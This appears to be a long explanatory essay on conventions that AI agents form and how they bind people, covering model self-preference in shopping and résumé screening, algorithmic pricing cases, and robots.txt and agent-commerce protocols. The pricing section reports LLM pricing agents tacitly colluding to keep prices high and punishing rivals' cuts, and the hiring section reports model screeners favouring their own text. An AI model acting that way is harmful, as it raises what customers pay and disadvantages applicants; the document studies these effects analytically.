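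It is less clear how far the agent pairs formed conventions. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of GPT-5 agents in a similar game, then matched up rounds from different pairs, so that the two speakers had never played together. An agent's words overlapped just as much with those of an agent from another pair as with its own partner's. When the researchers did the same with people, the overlap fell sharply. Much of the agents' common wording evidently came from training, as in the group experiment. But the rise from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game suggests that the agents in that study also learned something from play.

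Agent pairs became less accurate over repeated rounds of another game, reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). One partner described 12 baskets over four rounds while the other put them in order, and the two could chat freely. With GPT-5.2 set to answer without extended reasoning, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points a round when both partners were agents and by 15 when an agent described baskets to a person. It rose by 4 points a round when both partners were people.

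### Group pressure, the score and the model

The group and pair results conflict less than they seem to. A mixed pair is half agents, and the group that was half agents also agreed less well than people did among themselves. The group with 18 agents has no counterpart among pairs, because a person in that group who adopts one partner's wording will match most later partners too. A pair has no majority to join, and both players are equally able to keep their own wording.

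How success was measured may matter more. Chen and colleagues paid people for writing similar sentences about one figure, which a person could do by copying a sentence without finding it helpful. "An asymmetrical shape made of triangles and a square" would score well if everyone wrote it, but it would be little use for finding one tangram among ten, since all tangrams have the same seven pieces. Jones and colleagues' players had to understand each other. The cracked kettle case is closer to copying, because the customer can obey a ten-minute deadline without seeing any sense in it.

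The models could also account for the difference. In groups with eight agents, swapping one Qwen model for another changed agreement by 0.19, more than the 0.16 gap between the all-human group and the original group with eight agents. GPT-5 might well have produced different results in the group game. Running both games with the same model would be a simple way to find out.

### When agents choose among sellers

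Conventions can spread through selection without repeated contact. If shopping assistants recommend goods whose descriptions are written in a certain style, sellers who use that style sell more. Other sellers copy the style or lose business, whether or not they know why it works.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer text written by models, in the sense of picking it more often. They took 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and paired each item's human-written description with one written by a model. Five models then recommended one of the two, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants also chose, without knowing who had written what. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

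| Item | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

With text by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was still large for products (66% against 29%) but disappeared for films. The comparison with people matters because a model that picks the better text is not biased. It is also the weakest part of the experiment, since only six human assistants judged each type of item. In a separate advertising experiment, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 51% of people's clicks went to machine-written ads and 49% to human-written ones.

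The difference between those baselines affects how soon sellers would have to adapt. Suppose agents choose for a share *s* of shoppers, and a machine-written description competes with a human-written one. On Laurito and colleagues' product figures, the machine-written description wins 0.89*s* + 0.36(1 − *s*) of the sales, which exceeds half once *s* passes about 26%. If people are as indifferent as the clicks suggest, switching increases sales as soon as any shoppers use agents. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the price sellers and applicants must pay for access to a good model to avoid discrimination.

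*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) objected that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have responded to style rather than authorship. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defended the human texts as real ones, written mostly by experts. Whether the models respond to style or authorship makes little difference to a seller, since a human-written description loses the sale either way.

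Whether all models prefer the same style matters more. If each preferred its own prose, sellers would need a different description for every assistant, and no common standard would form. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for this by reanalysing 21,828 valid choices from Laurito and colleagues. After adjusting for how attractive each model's text was to all five models, and how strongly each model preferred machine-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could be due to chance, and a self-preference much above 4 points is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public.

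Other work also suggests that self-preference is weaker than first thought. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined questions on which the judging model's own answer was wrong or inferior, and compared how likely the model was to vote for that answer or for an equally poor one from another model. The two were often close, which suggests that the model was unsure about a hard question. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The evidence that models prefer machine-written text in general has held up better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally, while model judges strongly favoured the AI stories, again without labels.

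This preference probably comes from training, like the half refund that two assistants offer on their first day. It is not a convention in the sense used so far, because the models do not adjust to one another when they choose, but it could still become a de facto rule for sellers.

### When agents screen job applicants

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 real résumés written before AI writing tools were common. Models rewrote the summary at the top of each résumé, then each model chose between its own version and the human one. After controls for features of the writing such as length and tone, the larger models preferred their own versions by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point gap means a model chose its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9%. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as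 the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those with human-written summaries. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those by other models, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

These figures probably overstate the effect in practice, because the judges saw only the summaries and not the rest of the résumé. A much larger audit of cover letters supports this (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*). Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them out of 10. The largest advantage any model's letters had over the average was 0.45 points when the judges saw only the letters, and 0.12 when they also saw the résumé.

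Even small differences can change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues assigned letters written by one model to a job's 25 stronger candidates and letters written by another to the 25 weaker ones. When everyone used the same model, roughly two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25. In the worst combination of models, another 1.8 did. Judges preferred letters that echoed the job advertisement and were easy to read, and such features explained nearly all of the preference. Small models that run on a laptop did worst, which would hurt applicants who cannot pay for a better one, though many could use a free version of a commercial chatbot. The audit included no human-written letters, so it did not test the large gap between human and machine text that Xu and colleagues found.

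Newer models also struggle to treat equally qualified résumés equally. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found this in tests of nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When candidates are equally qualified, the wording of their résumés could therefore determine which one a model prefers.

Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could lock in the style that dominant models favour, but they did not test this. They found that simple fixes reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut its gap from 82 to 61 points, and adding the votes of two small models cut it to 30. An employer that knows about the pressure on applicants can therefore weaken it. Applicants also have other reasons to use AI, and surveys cited by Pagan and colleagues show that most already do. Pagan and colleagues also cite an analysis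 of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and reduced the hiring of able workers by 19%.

### Rules with money or rights at stake

In the word games, nobody is worse off if the group says "triangle" instead of "rabbit", as in the dinner game where neither diner cares about the restaurant. The refund case is like the dinner game where the diners have different favourites, because each procedure suits one side better. People who are willing to change a word for the sake of agreement might not accept a procedure that loses them half the price of a kettle.

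Higher stakes could make people either less compliant or more so. A customer with money to lose has a reason to complain, go to court or buy elsewhere, which the players could not do. But an applicant who badly needs work may adopt whatever style gets through the screening. The games also did not test whether players blamed someone who used a different word, so their results cannot establish that an agreed description had become a rule in Hart's sense.

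The selection experiments come closer to real stakes, since a shortlist decides who gets an interview. But no real applicant lost a job in them, and none of the experiments tracked sellers or applicants over time to see whether they changed their writing in response. A better test of imitation would have mixed groups of people and agents play the refund game. Agents would start by offering half refunds, and people would keep whatever refund they obtained and could pay a small fee to appeal. If people still settled for half as the share of agents rose, they would be conforming against their own interest, which word games can't test.

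## How pricing algorithms set what people pay

Pricing is probably the clearest case so far of software settling into a pattern that costs people money. Petrol stations, hotels, landlords and online shops use pricing algorithms, programs that set or recommend a price from data on costs, demand and what rivals charge. If several of these programs keep prices high together, customers pay more even though the sellers never discussed it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects rivals to answer a cut with cuts of their own. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the effect. It uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" to mean that algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

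### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two shops sell similar phone cables, which cost them $1 each, and set a new price every week. Shop A charges *p*₁ and shop B charges *p*₂. Shop A's weekly sales are

*q*₁ = 100*A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where *A*₁ = *e*^(8 − 4*p*₁) and *A*₂ = *e*^(8 − 4*p*₂)

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither shop. The formula and its numbers come from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, who took them from an earlier experiment. They give these profits:

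| A's price | B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.00 | $20.20 |

When both shops charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92. Customers would then pay 45 cents more per cable and buy about 22% fewer.

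If both shops charge $1.92, A can gain $7.30 for one week by cutting to $1.66, so a seller that cares only about the current week always cuts. But if B responds and both shops charge $1.47 the next week before returning to $1.92, that week costs A $11.50. The cut then pays only if A values a dollar next week at less than about 64 cents today. If prices never recovered, A would lose $11.50 every week, and cutting would pay only if A valued next week's dollar at less than about 39 cents.

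This works without a deal as long as each shop expects the other's response. The same threat that can keep both shops at $1.92 could also keep them at $1.70, where each earns $30.40. The price is therefore partly arbitrary, as Lewis's account of convention requires, although customers have no say in which price the sellers settle on.

More sellers make the pattern harder to sustain. If one of ten such shops undercut the price that earned the group the most, it would gain about $21.50 in a week, while each week of competitive pricing that followed would cost it only about $7. The others would have to keep their prices down for more than three weeks to make the cut unprofitable.

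### Programs that learn from their own profits

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could find this pattern by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round, it adjusts the score of the price it just charged, using the profit it made and the best score available in its new situation.

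When a pricing program undercuts a high price, it makes more money at first, so it raises the score it gives to cutting. Its rival loses sales, tries other prices, and learns that it earns more by cutting too. The first program then earns less, and because its scores include later profits, the score for cutting falls again. After enough repetition, both programs can learn to keep the price high.

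The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one of them cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues found the same when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

Fish and colleagues point out that programs like these need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any firm would use them. The result also depends on the learning method. According to the research review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), prices may end up competitive or not depending on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it did not charge.

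### Language models need no training period

Fish and colleagues replaced the learning programs with agents running on GPT-4, then a leading model, in experiments from December 2023 and January 2024. Two agents each set prices for one of two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Neither was told the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The researchers instructed both to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or price wars.

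Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The first repeated the instruction to protect profitability, and the second included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both, but much higher under the first, where the two firms' combined profit came close to what a single owner would have made. The reminder does not explain the difference, because agents given the first version also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more. A shop owner could easily write the first version without intending collusion, so anyone enforcing a law on instructions would have trouble telling innocent ones from harmful ones.

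The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, though this effect faded over several rounds. To test whether the agents' written plans affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the original effect they caused. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

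Another early experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), let agents choose how much of several goods to produce, and the agents divided the market among themselves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with a more capable model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length.

Fish and colleagues cite reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have started using generative AI for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

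### When collusion breaks down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent with one instructed to maximise only its immediate profit. In its written reasoning, the patient agent favoured holding its price at $1.65 to avoid a price war, while the other planned to slightly undercut any price increase. Large differences in patience made high prices harder to sustain, as the phone cable example predicts for a seller that ignores next week's profit.

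This seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues, who report that high prices survived when the two firms used different pricing agents and when the instructions told agents to discount the future. The two results are compatible if the discount was mild. In the example, a shop that values next week's dollar at 90 cents still has no reason to cut its price, and only a very impatient shop does. The choice of model may therefore matter less than what its owner asks for. A firm clearing old stock might want only today's profit, but most firms also want profit next year, so buyers can't rely on sellers' impatience to keep prices down.

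A large number of sellers is a more dependable obstacle to collusion. Economic theory and experiments with people both show that collusion is harder with more than two firms, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that most of the research concerns markets with only two. Laboratory experiments in which two agents keep prices high are therefore weak evidence about an online marketplace where fifty sellers offer the same kettle. They are more relevant to petrol stations, since many towns have only two.

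### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted it, so they searched each station's records for an abrupt, lasting shift in pricing behaviour of the kind software would cause, such as more frequent price changes. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software spread.

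A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because a station might buy software when it already expects its profits to change. The team therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Stations are more likely to use the software if their headquarters has adopted it, for reasons that should have little to do with local competition.

Margins, the gap between what a station charges and what its fuel costs, rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, that would add a little over 2 cents to the price.

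This pattern counts against the most innocent explanation, that software simply predicts what drivers will pay better than a manager does. If that were the reason, stations without rivals and stations that adopted alone should have gained too. It is also hard to see why a change in head office pricing policy, made when the software was bought, would raise margins only where the rival station had software as well. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, cautiously concluded in a later summary that adoption may have softened competition.

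Other markets may work differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raises prices for all sellers even when only some have it. Margins alone don't show how the stations' programs kept prices up. Each program might have learned to respond to the other's price cuts, as in the experiments, or the two stations might have bought software that the same vendor had designed to avoid aggressive pricing.

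### One vendor and many landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. If competing landlords all send RealPage their data and follow its advice, rents can rise together without any program learning to punish a rival for charging less.

In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that RealPage's software let landlords collude to raise rents. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The US Department of Justice, which had brought its own case, announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Newsday reported that under the deal, which still needed a judge's approval, the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

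The settlement's terms concentrate on what data the software can use:

- When it recommends a rent, the software can draw only on the landlord's own data and public information, according to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a law firm's analysis.
- RealPage can train its models on some nonpublic data, but only if the data are at least a year old. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that the software can't accept its own recommendations automatically unless the user has chosen that setting.
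- RealPage can't survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions of pricing strategy among them, as the Department of Justice explains in its account of the proposed judgment.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The terms last seven years, or possibly four if the department agrees to end them early, according to Mondaq.

These terms would do nothing about two programs that learn from each other's public prices. They work because a court can order RealPage, a single company, to change its software, but no single company created the behavior that two separate programs have learned.

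Some cases continue. In July 2026, Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reported that another landlord had settled in the federal case, and its *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported that a judge had cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's lawsuit. The settlements do not establish that the software raised rents unlawfully, because the parties settled before a court decided the question.

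### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not prohibit high prices. A court can order the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road to stop making deals, but it can hardly order them not to look at each other's signs. Liability under Section 1 therefore depends on whether rivals agreed, and sellers that only watch and match one another's prices do not violate it.

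A loose agreement on prices can still be illegal. In a 1960 case, an association of car dealers circulated a price list that its members could ignore. A court upheld the association's conviction because the competitors had agreed on the list as a starting point. The same rule limits what trade associations can recommend today.

The leading decision on shared pricing software is *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hotel guests sued several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same software to recommend room prices. The hotels adopted it one by one, beginning with Caesars in 2004 and Wynn in 2008, and the vendor advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. But the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and on appeal they dropped their claim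 that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software's recommendations.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the remaining argument, that the separate licences had together raised prices and that a court should weigh their effects on competition. Each licence required a hotel to pay for software but not to charge any particular price, so it did not restrain competition for rooms. The judges compared the vendor to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, all of them may charge for a later checkout, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

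The comparison between pricing software and research on sleeping habits is weaker than it looks, because the software may respond to a rival's price cut the next morning, whereas the research doesn't help a company predict how rivals will react to a cut. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objected that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that it can raise prices and make collusion easier. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (Arcieri, 2026).

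The decision leaves some uses of shared pricing software open to challenge. The court said its analysis might change if the vendor had shared the hotels' confidential information. RealPage's critics alleged that kind of sharing. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices. That question will matter more as firms let AI agents set prices without human approval.

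Programs that separately learn to charge high prices are even further from an agreement than the Las Vegas hotels, since their owners don't have to share a vendor or know what the programs are doing. But ignorance is not a safe defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that can't explain its pricing tool may struggle to convince prosecutors that there was no agreement, but prosecutors still have to prove there was one.

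### Two states write their own rules

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any industry and covers "common pricing algorithms". Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes these as algorithms that have two or more users and rely on competitors' data to set prices or other commercial terms. The law applies even if the data are public, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

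Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, a company can't use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce another company into adopting a recommended price or term. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may add little in practice, since conspiracies to fix prices were already illegal.

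California's amendments to the Cartwright Act make cases easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a plaintiff now needs only to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. Matching prices usually have an innocent explanation, so the easier standard could decide whether a case survives long enough for the plaintiff to see a company's internal documents. Morgan Lewis cautions in *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) that this standard may not apply in federal court.

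New York's law is stricter but applies only to housing. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* (2025) says it bans software that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords. Broadly, that means collecting data from several landlords, analysing them and recommending rents or lease terms. The law still targets unlawful agreements, but Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains that it treats a landlord who sets rents on such advice "knowingly or with reckless disregard" as having made one.

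RealPage sued to block the New York law, which took effect on 15 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). By September 2026, PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) was describing an increasingly complex patchwork of state rules. Terziev and Gulker object that vague and fragmented laws leave companies unsure what they can do without risking penalties (*Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, 2026). This objection is fair for a term such as "common pricing algorithm". If two competing shops ask the same chatbot to suggest prices and each pastes in the other's public prices, it is unclear whether the chatbot qualifies.

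Neither law clearly covers the pattern in the experiments. If two petrol stations each used their own software, neither program would have two users or collect data from landlords. Lawmakers have acted mainly against shared vendors, where they can identify a company and a flow of data.

### Paying without a legal rule

Drivers paid higher fuel margins that no court or legislature had to approve. In a town with two stations, a driver who needed petrol could pay the new price, drive to another town or go without. The pattern reached people and lasted without legal recognition, the last of the four steps from habit to law. If the renters' allegations are right, the rent cases are similar, although in those a company designed the software and the landlords chose to follow it.

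The practice eventually drew a legal response, but other habits of agents may not. High rents anger millions of tenants and cause harm that is easy to measure, while a ten-minute deadline for refunds might cost each customer a small sum and never lead to a lawsuit. California's law covers commercial terms as well as prices, so it could apply if shops conspired to use a common algorithm to set the deadline. If their agents had simply settled on ten minutes by dealing with one another, a customer would first have to identify an agreement.

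## How technical protocols become conditions of access

The people and companies that write a protocol do not control how hard it becomes to avoid. Once enough sites, shops and agents rely on it, everyone else may have to use it to be found, to sell, or to keep their work out of a dataset. The example with the longest record is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that web crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically, originally for search engines and now also to collect training data for AI models.

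### A voluntary rule for crawlers

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the robots.txt file in 1994, when a badly written crawler could overwhelm a web server by requesting pages too quickly. By June, he and other members of a mailing list for crawler developers had agreed on a format. They warned in their document that nobody enforced the format and that some crawlers might not use it.

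The file sits at a fixed address, the site's name followed by `/robots.txt`. A crawler that follows the protocol reads it before fetching anything else and looks for rules under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the rules for all crawlers. A shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /orders/
Allow: /orders/help
```

The shop uses its robots.txt file to ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, not to fetch anything. It asks other crawlers to skip its order pages except the help page, which they may fetch because the longer matching rule takes precedence. The file does not block anything, and a crawler that never reads it can fetch the same pages as a browser.

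The file's name and address are a convention in Lewis's sense, since another name would have worked as well. Obeying its rules is closer to Bicchieri's mixed-motive games, because a crawler's owner may want pages that the rules exclude. Search engines had little reason to ignore the file, since they needed the goodwill of site owners, who wanted the visitors that search engines sent. A developer collecting training text has more to gain from ignoring the file and sends fewer visitors back.

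For 28 years the protocol had no formal status. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued it as RFC 9309, written by Koster and three Google employees. The standard still describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization", but it specifies what a crawler should do when it can't get the file. If the server replies that the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server fails to answer properly, the crawler must assume everything is off limits. The standard therefore allows every crawler to fetch everything from a site whose owner has never heard of robots.txt.

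### Europe gives the file legal weight

A 2019 EU copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning computer analysis to find patterns. An owner can opt out by reserving the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

The directive does not mention robots.txt, but the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act does. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Developers who sign the code promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it, and to respect other suitable machine-readable formats in wide use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets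 the Act's requirements.

A photographer or publisher who wants to opt out in Europe now has a strong reason to write a robots.txt file, even if she finds the format crude. The code's drafters picked the format because crawlers already read it. The legislators never chose it, and Koster's mailing list had no authority over photographers or publishers.

### What courts have made of robots.txt

An early American case gave legal effect to a website owner's decision not to use this kind of convention. Blake Field, a lawyer, sued Google for showing stored copies of pages from his website. He knew that a standard "no-archive" tag would have prevented this, but left it out. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence by doing so. A New York court rejected a similar argument in 2013, when Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, said that publishers who did not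 use robots.txt had agreed to copying. The judge thought that accepting this argument would unfairly make copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement.

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had copied its articles although its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. It claimed that this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The judge dismissed that claim on 15 December in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. He added that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which means something like decrypting a work or breaking into a computer.

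Ziff Davis then proposed an amended complaint. It alleged that reputable companies configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file before reconfiguring GPTBot to bypass it. Three days after the first order, Stein refused to allow the amendment. He wrote that even if all reputable operators complied, that would not change the "precatory nature" of the requests, meaning that they only express a wish. Widespread compliance therefore could not make robots.txt a control under this statute. The ruling did not make the copying lawful, and Ziff Davis's main claims of copyright infringement continued.

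An older case, *Healthcare Advocates* (2007), had reached the opposite conclusion on unusual facts. A federal court in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as a technological measure because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, would not display a page if the site's robots.txt file excluded it. The court warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general, as Stein pointed out in a footnote.

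European courts have had to decide whether copyright owners opted out in the right form. In October 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Dutch news publishers that had used robots.txt to exclude several named AI crawlers. Their list did not include the defendant, a news service called HowardsHome, so the court did not accept that the publishers had reserved their rights against it.

The Hamburg case concerned an opt-out written in ordinary language. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with captions. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated programs. The regional court found for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that terms in plain language might count as machine-readable, since modern AI can read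 them. In December 2025 the appeal court also found for LAION. It held that the agency's terms were not machine-readable with the technology of 2021 and allowed a further appeal.

These rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The DMCA protects barriers, and a request is not a barrier, whereas the European directive gives effect to an owner's wishes if they are expressed in a suitable form. The same two lines of text can therefore have legal force in Hamburg but none under the DMCA in New York. The Nevada and New York rulings on implied licences are harder to reconcile, because they differ on whether someone who fails to use a common protocol has agreed to anything.

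### Successors that build on the old file

The main weakness of robots.txt is that a site owner can address a crawler by name but cannot say what it may do with a page. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data depends on each company running a separate crawler, or at least recognising a separate name, for each purpose.

Several projects aim to let website owners state how automated systems may use their content. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, introduced "content signals", lines in robots.txt that separately allow or refuse search, use in AI answers and AI training. That December, a group of publishers and web companies released the finished specification for Really Simple Licensing, which lets an owner point from robots.txt to licence terms, including a price. An IETF working group began writing a common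 vocabulary for AI preferences in January 2025 and had not finished by the end of that year. In December 2025 the European Commission began consulting on a list of opt-out formats that AI developers would have to recognise.

All of these except the Commission's list were designed to work through robots.txt, because crawlers already look there. They are still requests, which crawlers can ignore. Cloudflare also stops crawlers at the server. Since July 2025 it has blocked known AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, and it lets some owners charge crawlers for each page. By Stein's reasoning, an owner who wants the protection of the anti-circumvention rule needs this kind of barrier.

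### Protocols for agents that shop

Agents need more than a list of forbidden pages. To return a jacket, an agent has to find the right part of the shop, prove whom it acts for, see the order and change it. Companies have written a different protocol for nearly every one of these steps. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, lists most of the main protocols and their authors. The table includes these and Google's payment protocol, AP2.

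| Protocol | Who wrote it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | Connects an AI application to tools and data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, now a Linux Foundation project | Lets two agents exchange messages |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and retailers | Covers finding a product, checkout and after-sales service |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets a customer check out inside an assistant |
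| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Records what the customer authorised an agent to pay for |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa and Cloudflare | Proves an agent's identity on each request |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) | Decagon and Instinct | Proves an agent's identity and its customer's authority to another agent |
| Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy") | Sierra and Meta | Covers sign-in and what an agent may do at a company |

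Under ACP, the assistant opens a checkout session, the shop replies with the basket, delivery options and total, and the assistant sends any changes. To complete the purchase, the assistant passes on a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so the shop never sees the card number. As Sienna explains in *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*, the shop remains the merchant of record, the party legally responsible for the sale.

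AP2 deals with disputes about what the customer wanted. In the version Google launched in September 2025, the customer signs digital "mandates". One records her instructions, such as a type of shoe and a maximum price, and another records the exact basket. If the wrong shoes arrive, the bank can compare the order with what she signed. More than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed the launch, according to *Google launches new protocol for agent-driven purchases* (Brandom, 2025). The protocol works with agents on any large language model, according to *Agents of Commerce*.

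TAP lets a shop distinguish a known shopping agent from a bot that merely uses its name, which robots.txt can't do. The agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the shop checks the signature against a public key.

### How Poppy admits an agent

Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for companies, announced Poppy with Meta on 6 October 2026, naming Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as partners. The Personal Agent Protocol project says on its website that currently either the company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything she can. Poppy lets a hotel, for example, allow any agent to search for rooms, show reservations only after the customer signs in, and require her approval for a booking.

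A return under Poppy would go roughly like this:

1. The shop publishes a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address on its site, much as it publishes robots.txt. The file lists the permissions an agent can request and how to reach the shop's own agent.
2. The customer's agent reads the file and starts a session without signing in. It can already ask general questions about returns.
3. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and chooses what the agent may do. One permission might let it see her orders and another let it change them.
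4. The shop issues the agent a token that carries those permissions, and checks the token when the agent makes a request.
5. For an action with serious consequences, the shop can send a proposal. The customer approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it.

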